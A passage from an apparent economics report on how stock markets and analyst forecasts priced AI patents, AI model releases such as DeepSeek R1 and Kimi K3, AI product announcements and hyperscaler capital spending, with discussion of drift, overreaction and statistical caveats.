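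In industries with high exposure to AI, stocks of companies with large research incentives returned 0.71% a month more than stocks of companies with none. In industries with low exposure the gap was 0.09%, so the difference attributed to AI is 0.62% a month. The table shows this result beside the simple patent comparison, using three ways of weighting companies. The numbers in brackets are t-statistics, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. The usual threshold for significance is about 2.

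| Monthly abnormal return | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count for more | Average of small and large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI patents, compared with only other patents | 0.32% (2.2) | 0.37% (2.2) | 0.52% (2.5) |
| Extra return to research incentives in industries exposed to AI | 0.89% (3.7) | 0.38% (2.1) | 0.62% (3.3) |

In the simple comparison, the effect is slightly larger when big companies count for more, so there is no sign that drift is confined to small companies, even though the argument about rewards for research would predict that it is. With the instrument, the pattern reverses, and the effect is much larger when small companies count as much as big ones.

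Ahmadi and colleagues also used the instrument to estimate how long the drift lasts. A typical increase in AI patents was followed by extra returns of 8 basis points a month in the first year, 6 in the second and 7 in the third. In the fourth year, the effect was no longer significant in their main measure but was still significant in two of the other four. Three years is therefore a rough estimate of how long the correction took.

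The instrument has two weaknesses as evidence of slow pricing. Industries exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and technology companies may gain more from any kind of research. The paper tests for this in its analysis of profits and risk, but not in its analysis of stock returns, which relies on industry controls and standard risk models.

A more serious problem is hindsight. The exposure scores come from a 2021 study that asked people about AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, in which researchers had recorded progress since 2010. An investor in 1995 could not have used these scores. If AI-related industries did unexpectedly well, the method would show high returns even if investors had made no mistake. Hindsight affects the simple patent comparison less, since the patents were public at the time. But the labels date from 2022, and economists chose to study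 AI patents knowing that AI had succeeded.

### Lower risk as the source of value

Extra profits explain little of the gain in value. Ahmadi and colleagues estimate that 10% more AI patents raised a company's profits by 0.7% of its assets in the following year, but the effect was no longer significant a year later. The reduction in risk lasted at least five years. The same increase in patents reduced the volatility of profits by about 7% and that of the share price by about 2%. The shares also became less sensitive to the overall market.

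A company can become safer in this way if AI helps it forecast demand, monitor its operations or adjust to changing conditions. Ahmadi and colleagues found that sales and costs became steadier and companies held less inventory. Patents also prevent competitors from copying the technology, which may strengthen a company's position with customers and suppliers.

Lower risk can raise a share price even if profits stay the same. A share that pays $5 a year forever would rise from $100 to about $116 if investors accepted a return of 4.3% instead of 5% because the company had become safer. The price would rise immediately if investors recognised the change straight away, but if they took three years, the shares would return about 5 percentage points a year more than usual over that period.

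One suggested explanation is that few people understood both AI and how to value it, and that a lasting fall in risk is harder to value than a rise in next year's profits. These companies became safer, which also counts against the simplest risk explanation, that their higher returns were compensation for greater risk.

The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe, however. If it held for larger increases, doubling a company's AI patents would reduce the volatility of its profits by nearly 40%. Without the instrument, there was no significant effect on the level or volatility of profits. The explanation for the drift therefore depends heavily on the instrument being valid.

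### Whether the drift has ended

The paper's abstract reports that investors did not learn, except in the past five years. The introduction adds that the first reaction to AI patents remained small in those years, but significant drift no longer followed. The paper does not specify which five years these are or include a table for this result. Its main return tests end in June 2019, and its section on changes over time reports no significant difference in later returns during the sample. Kecskes's earlier summary of the same project, *Producing AI Innovation and Its Value Implications*, reported no learning over three decades and made no exception.

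The first reaction to AI patent grants did not grow when the drift disappeared. It should have grown if investors had learned to value the patents at the grant. They had had the chance to learn, since by then they had seen AI succeed and traders had had years to read the earlier studies of patents. Investors could have priced the research earlier, perhaps when the application became public, or AI patents could have become less valuable as more companies obtained them. Returns after the grant would not show either change.

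Five years may also be too short to detect the effect. Over the 336 months of the full sample, the standard error of the 0.52% monthly return was about 0.20%. With 60 months of equally noisy returns, it would be about 0.48%, almost as large as the effect. Even if the effect had stayed the same size, a five-year test would detect statistically significant drift only about one time in five. On average, an effect of this size takes about 17 years of data to reach the usual threshold for significance.

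The AI boom could also have hidden the drift, if the five years include it. Enthusiastic investors may have bid up companies with a plausible connection to AI whether or not they held AI patents, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Or investors may have overvalued some AI patents and undervalued others, so the later losses and gains cancelled out. Prices could then be wrong more often than before with no drift on average.

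In a second study with more recent data, *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined patents from 2001 to 2023. They selected companies that were above the median in both patenting and the share of it devoted to AI. These companies earned abnormal returns of 0.32% a month when weighted equally, and 0.19% when weighted by size, up to a cap. Companies that patented as actively but focused less on AI earned no significant abnormal return.

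These figures are averages over the whole period, so they cannot show whether the drift disappeared near the end. The sample also includes more of the AI industry than the study's title suggests, because the study counts only software and data-processing firms as IT and leaves chipmakers among the non-IT firms. The boom in AI chips may therefore account for part of the return.

Low statistical power alone could explain the missing drift, so the exception is weak evidence about whether investors have learned. A larger initial reaction to AI patents, followed by less drift, would be much stronger evidence that they have.

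### Risk models, chance and publication

Lower volatility does not settle the question of risk, because the size of an abnormal return depends on the model of normal returns. In Ahmadi and colleagues' main model, the coefficients on the other factors, when significant, tended to match those of expensive growth companies with weak profits and heavy investment for companies with many AI patents. The model predicts low returns for such companies, so an ordinary return can count as a high abnormal one.

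Suppose companies with many AI patents earn 0.3% a month more than others, and the model predicts that they should earn 0.2% less. Their abnormal return is 0.5% a month, even though investors earned only 0.3% more from them than from other companies. The results are weaker with simpler models, which the paper interprets as a sign that AI companies carry less risk. The main model may instead predict returns that are too low for research-intensive companies, because research spending reduces their reported profits. Either way, some of the 5% depends on the choice of model.

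Such findings could also arise by chance. Researchers can sort companies by hundreds of characteristics, and about one in 20 of those that don't predict returns will still pass the usual significance test. Ahmadi and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting many versions of their test. Of 15 comparisons between companies with the most AI patents and those with only other patents, 13 were significant at the 5% level. But the versions use mostly the same companies over the same years, so the results are far from independent.

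The usual way to check whether a finding was luck is to test it on data from after the original sample. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, 2016) does this for 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns from trading on the predictors were 26% lower than in the original data between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% fall is an upper estimate of how much of the original return was due to chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall to traders who read the research and acted on it.

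If the AI-patent effect followed the same pattern, it would fall from 5% a year to 3.7% outside the original sample and about 2.1% after publication. The same post-publication decline would reduce the 6% from demographic forecasts to about 2.5%, and the 11% from research records to less than 5%. These rates of decline are averages across very different predictors, and trading costs would reduce the profits further.

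The further fall in returns after publication, if large, also suggests that part of the original return came from mistakes that traders could correct. If the returns were purely a reward for bearing risk, investors would still require that reward after reading about it. The remaining return could be a reward for risk or the result of mistakes that cost too much to correct.

### AI patents and frontier knowledge

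Even if investors are slow to price AI patents, they may promptly price the knowledge that matters most for AI progress. The "AI patent" label covers eight technologies, including planning and control, computer vision and specialised hardware. Company-years with at least one AI patent had 6.5 on average, of which only 0.78 involved machine learning and 0.35 natural language processing, the fields closest to today's language models. Most of the drift that Ahmadi and colleagues measured may therefore have followed patents with little connection to the technology behind the current AI boom.

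Examples of the AI patents include Boeing's automatic engine controls, Coca-Cola's drinks dispensers and Chevron's forecasts of oil production. IBM received the most AI patents by a wide margin, about 1,500 a year, and General Electric ranked fifth. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was not in the top 20. Listed US companies received about 45% of all AI patents, and the study does not cover the rest because their owners had no US share price.

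Evidence on how innovative AI patents are is mixed. Ahmadi and colleagues report that about 60% of AI patents in the 1990s were breakthroughs, meaning they differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. By the early 2010s the share was 25%, still roughly four times that of other patents. *Economic Value of AI Innovation* (Mahmud, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), a preliminary paper, found AI patents less radical than comparable IT patents, even though the stock market valued them more highly. The comparison groups differ, so both findings could be correct.

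Much frontier knowledge appears in papers, software and test results instead. One example is AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew attention to deep learning. Chen and colleagues found that, after AlexNet, AI patents became 32% more valuable at companies with a high potential to benefit from AI. Their measure of value again comes from share prices around the patent grants.

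This suggests that a public research result eventually affected how investors valued companies outside software. But the test measures reactions to patents, so it cannot show how much of AlexNet's importance investors recognised in 2012. Investors who understood the result immediately might have bought shares long before the patents arrived. Testing for slow pricing would require following the companies' returns from the contest onward.

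### Investors who use language models

If investors are slow because technical information takes effort to understand, AI might make them faster. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised what happened next.

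For portfolios of companies in the news, GPT-4's answers predicted the direction of the first price move on about 90% of days. They also predicted drift over the next one or two days, especially for small companies and after bad news. A strategy based on overnight headlines earned 34 basis points a day before trading costs, but it required daily trading, so only investors with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it.

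The amount of drift depended on the kind of news. Investors quickly priced in earnings reports, partnerships and clinical trial results. They were slower to price in insiders' share trades and presentations at specialised conferences, two of the subjects on which GPT-4 had the largest advantage over the weaker GPT-3.5 in predicting drift. Technical news about AI may be more like a specialised presentation than an earnings report, although the conferences on which GPT-4 had its largest advantage were about health care.

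Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the strategy became less profitable as language models improved and spread. Its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They call this suggestive evidence that the use of language models is making prices more efficient.

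The timing makes that explanation doubtful. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the largest fall came before most investors could have used it. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year also has a standard error of about 1, so the fall between 2022 and 2023 could be chance. Other market changes may have contributed, including competition from trading firms that already used older software to read the news.

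Better reading of headlines would correct price drift that lasts a day or two, but the drift after AI patents lasted about three years. A trader who recognises it must still hold the shares for that long. Language models can reduce the work of studying patents and papers, but they do not make a fund's clients more willing to wait that long for returns.

More capable models could make prices reflect less private information. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) distinguishes between analysing public records and discovering new facts. Suppose an investor learns privately that a supplier has received unusually large orders. If a model has already inferred strong sales from public reports, the investor will revise their forecast less and trade less on the private information, so less of it will reach the price.

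In Shimao's simulated market, the spread of advanced AI meant that prices added about 13% less information to a thorough analysis of public data. Investors who could do only a simple analysis learned about 36% more from prices than before, because other investors' trades conveyed the results of the better analysis. An experiment with real language models fits part of this account. GPT-6.1 Sol revised its earnings forecasts about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did when given the same hypothetical private estimate.

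Most slow-moving technical information about AI is public, so Shimao's account implies that wider use of language models should help stock prices reflect it. Prices might also become less informative about unpublished progress inside AI companies. The evidence for both effects comes mainly from theory and simulation, and no study has yet shown that language models shorten the price drift after technical news about AI.

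## How stocks moved when AI models, products and warnings were published

On Sunday, 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about two experimental cancer drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. EntreMed, a small American company, held the rights to them. Its shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, and they closed above $30 for the next three weeks. Shares in other biotechnology companies also rose. But the journal *Nature* had published the result more than five months earlier, and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported it then.

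Investors either priced the discovery five months late, if it was worth $30 a share, or overpaid for old news. Some overreaction is hard to deny, because anybody who bought at Monday's opening price had lost 39% by the close. Whether the rest of the rise was justified depends on what the drugs were worth, which the share price can't show. AI releases raise the same problem, since much of what excites or alarms investors on the day has often been public for some time.

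### ChatGPT and NVIDIA's sales forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied which companies' shares gained from it. They used AI to classify how exposed work tasks were to the technology, then combined the results into a score for each company's workforce. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports their finding that shares of highly exposed companies rose about 5% relative to those of less exposed ones. The effect was stronger at companies with data assets, and it was distinct from any gain from selling AI products. Investors apparently expected shareholders to keep some of the savings on labour.

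Whether that counts as prompt depends on the starting date. OpenAI had been selling access to earlier models of the same family since 2020, so a careful investor could have worked out much of this two years before. But ChatGPT was better than those models and far easier to use, and its rapid spread was new information about demand. The 5% therefore includes both a late response to known technology and a quick response to new facts, and nobody can say how much of it was due to each.

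NVIDIA's sales forecast of May 2023 is a simpler case. After the market closed on May 24, the company forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter then under way. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion. The shares rose 24% the next day. Investors reacted quickly, as theories of limited attention predict for a large, easily understood number with a clear release date.

The jump also shows that investors had underestimated demand for AI chips in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They had responded to that demand to some extent, since NVIDIA's shares had already doubled in 2023 before the forecast. It is unclear whether public technical information would have led them to $11 billion, because outsiders did not know how much NVIDIA's customers had ordered. NVIDIA later reported $13.5 billion for the quarter, and its shares ended the year about 30% above their level after the jump.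 That rise is not clear evidence of drift, because NVIDIA kept publishing better results than analysts expected, and each was new information.

### DeepSeek R1: a quiet week, then a crash

The best-known late reaction to an AI release followed DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, published the model on 20 January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1-preview. It also released the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its answers, so anyone with enough computing power could run it.

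*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, compares the release of that Chinese model with the release of another, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 18 months later.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Period in which prices moved | 24–27 January | 15–17 July |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
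| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Each percentage is the change from the closing price on the first day of the period to the closing price on the last. Since 25 and 26 January 2025 fell on a weekend, the R1 column shows losses from only one trading day, Monday the 27th. NVIDIA lost about $590 billion in market value that day.

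Taboga attributes the fall to what R1 implied about costs. If DeepSeek could train and run such a model for a fraction of what American companies spent, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. But DeepSeek had published the most striking figure a month earlier, on 27 December 2024, in a technical report on the base model from which it built R1. The report estimated the training cost at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Estimates put the computing cost of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about $79 million.

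Part of the delay looks like the gradual spread of news. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts, notes that R1 drew immediate attention among machine-learning specialists. The wider public reaction peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. That sequence resembles Hong and Stein's model, in which news reaches one group of investors after another. But the study dates the peak partly by the stock market's fall, so it can't show that public attention caused the fall.

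Investors may also have waited out of caution. DeepSeek had reported its own costs, and outside analysts later questioned them. An investor who waited for others to test the model may have been prudent rather than inattentive, and Taboga finds that prices moved once adoption figures and independent analyses had circulated. The December figure was also less alarming when it appeared, because DeepSeek had not yet shown that it could turn a cheap base model into a rival to o1. A week is therefore a fairer measure of the delay than the time since December, and part of that week was spent checking DeepSeek's claims.

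### Whether the fall was too large

Demand for chips kept growing. NVIDIA's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share handled by the closed models of four leading US companies fell from 64% to 23%, but those models still processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as before. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. NVIDIA's shares also recovered, taking the company's value from about $3.5 trillion before the crash to more than $5 trillion in October 2025.

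All this suggests the 17% fall was an overreaction, but doesn't prove it. The fall would have been justified if R1 had created a one-in-three chance that NVIDIA would lose half its value. The fact that NVIDIA didn't lose half its value is at most very weak evidence against that estimate. Chip demand also grew for reasons other than cheap models, such as the spread of AI agents, which use many more tokens per task.

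The same episode can show both delay and overreaction. If R1 should have reduced NVIDIA's value by 5%, the shares were about 5% too expensive for most of a week and about 13% too cheap after that Monday. Investors could easily produce this pattern by ignoring a subject until it becomes dramatic, or by suddenly changing their model, as Hong, Stein and Yu describe.

Both criticisms assume, though, that R1 was bad news for NVIDIA. If cheaper models increase demand for chips, investors were right to stay calm after the release, or should even have bid the stock up, and the panic on the 27th was a mistake rather than a delayed reaction to a real loss. Whether investors underreacted in the first week therefore depends on how cheaper models affect chip demand, which specialists still dispute and stock prices can't settle.

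Taboga cautions against reading much into the figures, which are raw returns with no adjustment for the general market. Companies were publishing their quarterly results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares and reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Such news may have deepened or reduced the losses, so the models' effect could be larger or smaller than the figures suggest. Taboga also based the periods on market commentary, and so chose them knowing when prices had moved. A two-day window around R1's release, fixed in advance, would have missed the crash.

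### Why Kimi K3 moved prices at once

Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, and they sold different shares. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for reasoning, coding and knowledge. Running the full set of tests on K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on some slightly weaker models. K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compares.

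K3 added another supplier of nearly the best models at nearly the usual price, and did not suggest that AI would need fewer chips. The added competition mattered most to companies that sold little besides AI models. Shares of Zhipu AI, which had the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, fell 35%. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have large other businesses, fell about 1%.

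This difference is better evidence than the fall in the S&P 500, because a war or a revaluation of chip shares would be unlikely to take a third off Zhipu AI while leaving Tencent almost untouched. Other news about Zhipu AI may have come out on the same days, but the simplest explanation is that investors understood within two days whom K3 threatened, and so priced at least the direction of its effect promptly. It is harder to judge whether the size of the fall was right. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing capacity to serve its customers, and Anthropic soon released a model that scored higher. Both facts suggest that K3 was less of a threat than it first appeared, but they aren't enough to work out what Zhipu AI was worth.

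Investors may have learned from R1 to watch Chinese releases. K3 was also easier to interpret, because anyone could read its test scores and price on the first day, while interpreting R1 required a view about future chip demand. Two episodes are too few to separate these explanations.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

Investors can also react to AI products long before the products affect any company's sales. The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications instead of buying them. The selling accelerated after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work (Herbert, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*,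 Financial Times, in Arabic).

The index recovered, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. Forecasts of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, the opposite of what sellers had feared. By 26 November, after a general fall in technology shares, software stocks were slightly down for the year. The spring sell-off looks like an overreaction for the sector as a whole.

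Software stocks had diverged widely by late November. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell cybersecurity, had gained 72% and 89% since the start of the year. Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. Investors may well have been right that AI would damage some software companies, but in the spring they sold good and bad prospects together. That would mean they overreacted at some companies and underreacted at others, and the underreaction wouldn't be visible in an index's recovery. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at Man Group whom Herbert quotes, describes 2026 as a guessing game in which investors made rather hasty judgments.

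Even the conclusion about the sector is provisional. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat. If investors correctly price in a loss two years ahead, the price will look wrong until the loss occurs.

Chip shares, by contrast, fell. Earlier in the year, hedge funds' favourite bet had been to hold more chip shares than usual and fewer software shares. On 6 October, the Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 87.5% for 2026. Seven weeks later, the chip companies in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year. Herbert attributes part of the fall to the Democrats' victory in the November elections, which raised fears of a political reaction against data centres. AI shares can evidently move a lot without any technical news.

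### IBM and an old programming language

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published a post saying its Claude Code tool could automate much of the slow work of understanding old COBOL systems before replacing them. COBOL is a programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM's mainframes. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day. It was their biggest daily fall since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026), and it brought their loss for February to 27%.

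As with EntreMed, little of this was new. Fortune (2026) points out that IBM had long sold its own tools, some using AI, to modernise COBOL programs. Anthropic had held a public webinar in August 2025 on using Claude Code in finance, including to modernise old systems. Investors had either overlooked a real threat for six months or overreacted to a product announcement.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes a small event study of the episode. Shares in eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems, including IBM, lost an average of 6.4% relative to a group of software and cloud companies over a three-day window centred on 24 February. Nearly all of the loss came on the 23rd, the day of the post, and less than one percentage point came on the next two days. Extending the window to three days on either side of the 24th increases the loss to 7.6%,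 and the shares did not rebound that week.

The eight companies had also lost 2.2% around 27 January, when Anthropic held another webinar about using Claude Code in their line of work. Prices may have been adjusting in stages as the news spread. But Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and the comparison group is poor because it includes Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, whose shares investors were also selling then out of fear of AI.

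Another of Gong's results casts doubt on the COBOL explanation. Cheaper modernisation should help banks and insurers that still depend on old systems, yet 16 such companies lost 2.6% in the same three days. Some of that loss probably had nothing to do with COBOL.

By 5 November, IBM's shares were again close to their level before the February fall, opening at $256.21, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM Drops Nearly 4% in a Single Session to $246* (2026). By 17 November they had fallen to $231.81 in a wider technology sell-off. In July they had dropped 25% in a single day, and IBM had reported a 42% fall in mainframe revenue for the second quarter, which Moadel (2026), in *IBM Is Down 21% This Year*, links to an ageing product line. In October the company reported 10% growth in its transaction-processing software, which runs on mainframes.

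The November price is weak evidence of whether the February fall was justified, because there had been so much other news since. The autumn results count against the idea that customers were already abandoning their mainframes, but they are weaker evidence about the longer term, since replacing a bank's core systems takes years even with Claude's help.

### The Citrini essay

A second text was circulating when IBM fell. On Sunday, 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay of about 7,000 words called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as if from June 2028, after AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, consumer spending has collapsed and loans to software companies have gone bad. The introduction describes it as a scenario, not a prediction.

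On the Monday, shares in American Express fell by 7.2%, DoorDash by 6.6% and the investment firm KKR by 8.9%, according to a CNN report in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence* (2026). Citrini had named all three companies. Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. American Express is one of the 16 financial companies in Gong's study, so Citrini's essay may explain part of the group's puzzling loss.

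The essay was one of four possible causes of the drop that day. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, mentions uncertainty about trade policy, and Digital Today adds the COBOL post and a warning about the AI rally from the writer Nassim Taleb. With so many possible causes, the best one can do is compare companies that the essay named with similar ones that it didn't.

If the essay did move prices, overreaction is the natural explanation, because the essay was fiction and contained no new facts. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). CrowdStrike's 72% gain by November is consistent with overreaction, though part of the gain came from a wave of cybersecurity spending that few people could have counted on in February.

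Another possibility is that investors needed a good argument to see what public facts implied. If Citrini was even partly right about payment companies, the fall on 23 February was a late correction, though it is odd that it took a work of fiction to cause it. The essay sets its crisis in 2028, so a recovery in 2026 would not refute it.

### Releases that nobody remembers

Everyone who discusses these episodes knows how they turned out. DeepSeek's December 2024 report and Anthropic's August 2025 webinar became interesting only because of a later crash. AI companies and researchers publish similar material every week, and most of it is forgotten and has no visible effect on share prices. A fair assessment of the market would include all of it.

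Selecting only memorable cases can suggest a pattern where none exists. If a share typically moves 2% a day for random reasons, then across the days of 100 AI releases that have no effect on its value, its worst daily fall will be about 5%. A journalist could easily attribute that fall to the release. Chance alone could explain many of the smaller moves cited in commentary on AI shares, but not the falls of 17% at NVIDIA and 13% at IBM.

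The way we choose episodes also affects whether investors appear to have overreacted or underreacted. If we choose episodes because the price moved violently, we'll collect cases in which investors overreacted, and these tend to reverse. Choosing them because the technology later succeeded, as with ChatGPT, will give us cases in which investors seem to have been slow. We therefore can't learn which mistake is more common from even a long list of famous episodes. Economists who study bond yields around AI releases face the same problem when they choose their dates.

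Borri and colleagues studied many releases together. They measured worldwide growth in AI use from 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, and estimated how closely each company's share price moved with that growth. Over the five days around releases by the leading AI developers, the companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use outperformed those whose shares moved least closely with it by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only marginally significant. Other developers' releases had smaller effects. The typical release seems to move relative prices by a percent or two, far less than in the famous cases.

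The weeks without major releases are more relevant to slow-moving information. Steady progress leaves no event to study, but researchers can look for drift by comparing companies' long-run returns. Over the whole period, the fifth of companies most closely linked to AI outperformed the least closely linked fifth by 0.60% a week. When Borri and colleagues left out the weeks of major releases, the gap was 0.34% a week, or about 19% a year.

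The gap could arise because investors were slow to price in gradual progress, or because AI use grew faster than reasonable people had forecast, so that good news kept arriving in small amounts. Part of it could be a reward for risk, though 19% a year would be extraordinarily high. The data cover only 28 months, all during a boom, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, with developers probably over-represented. A similar gap over a period in which AI progress disappointed investors would be much more convincing evidence of slow pricing.

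## Whether forecasts of AI spending and AI progress are revised too slowly

Share prices reflect investors' expectations only indirectly, because they also depend on interest rates and on how much investors fear risk. Published forecasts state expectations directly, with a number and a date, so researchers can check whether the people who follow AI most closely revise their expectations too slowly. Two kinds of forecast are useful here: forecasts of capital spending (capex) by the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), and forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

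### A test for slow revision

A forecaster who already expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. Good forecasts therefore change only in response to news, and nobody can predict the direction of the next revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test this with a regression on consensus forecasts, which are averages across forecasters:

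outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If the slope b is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the consensus forecast after an upward revision and fall short of it after a downward one, which means the consensus adjusts too little. If b is negative, the consensus adjusts too much.

Suppose analysts expect a company to spend $100 billion, and then see evidence that it will spend $120 billion. If half of them update at once, the consensus rises to $110 billion. The revision and the remaining error are both $10 billion, so b is 1. If only a quarter update, a revision of $5 billion leaves an error of $15 billion, and b is 3. If they all overreact and forecast $130 billion, a revision of $30 billion leaves an error of minus $10 billion, and b is −1/3.

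The constant a measures a fixed bias in the forecasts. Forecasters who are always $10 billion too low have a constant of $10 billion, but their slope is zero because they respond to news by the right amount.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of slow adjustment among professional forecasters in the United States and elsewhere. A consensus can lag even if every forecaster behind it is rational. Suppose each analyst gets a separate signal of the new $120 billion figure, noisy enough that a sensible analyst moves only halfway towards it. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the analysts' errors but not their caution, so the consensus again stops at $110 billion.

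Economists disagree about how much of the lag this explains. Jeff Fuhrer finds that individual forecasters also revise too little, in surveys of American consumers and of American and European professionals. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues find that individual professionals more often revise too much. Forecasters may also change their minds before they change their published numbers. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) shows that professional inflation forecasts tend to stay the same for a while and then change sharply.

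### Three years of capex forecasts

According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% in both years. The first two forecasts in the table are approximate because they apply the 20% to annual totals from the fund manager Vanguard.

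| Year of spending | Date of forecast | Consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Start of 2024 | about $185 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | Start of 2025 | about $290 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | October 2025 | $465 billion | year not over |
| 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | |
| 2026 | January 2026 | about $540 billion | |
| 2026 | February 2026 | $667 billion | |
| 2026 | August 2026 | $794 billion | |

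The February figure comes from Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026), which reports that the figure had risen by $127 billion since companies began publishing their fourth-quarter results. Subtracting that increase gives the January figure. The August figure comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

The $794 billion is still a projection, but much of the money has already been spent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the reported spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $515 billion for the first nine months. *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives $493 billion for the same period and cites a consensus forecast of $720 billion for the four companies' full-year spending, from the data firm FactSet. The larger totals in the table generally also include Oracle.

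Analysts adjusted somewhat after their first two misses, and in January 2026 they expected growth of about 30% instead of 20%. But spending is now on course to grow by about 90%, so this miss will be the largest yet. Goldman Sachs, which had pointed out the earlier misses, also underestimated spending. In December its analysts suggested that spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of about $727 billion, and in February their upside case was $700–725 billion.

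The 2026 column shows persistent underestimation, but the regression would not support reading it as slow revision. If spending does come to $794 billion, the December revision of $62 billion left an error of $267 billion, January's $13 billion left $254 billion, and February's $127 billion left $127 billion. Every forecast was too low, yet the fitted slope would be negative, the usual sign of overreaction, because the biggest revision left the smallest error. Three forecasts of the same year are also far too few to estimate a slope, since they share a single outcome.

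Forecasts for 2027 have risen even more. By August, analysts had raised their estimates of five hyperscalers' spending in fiscal 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade, according to Barron's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Nobody knows yet whether these forecasts are still too low, though Goldman Sachs thought they were in August. In October, the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth at nine companies, four of them Chinese, from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

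### Whether analysts should have known

The companies underestimated their own spending too. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for 2026 at a little over $640 billion as of January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and at $720–745 billion as of July. An analyst who forecast $800 billion in January would have contradicted the people who set the budgets. That is risky, because analysts are blamed less for a mistake that everybody else made too.

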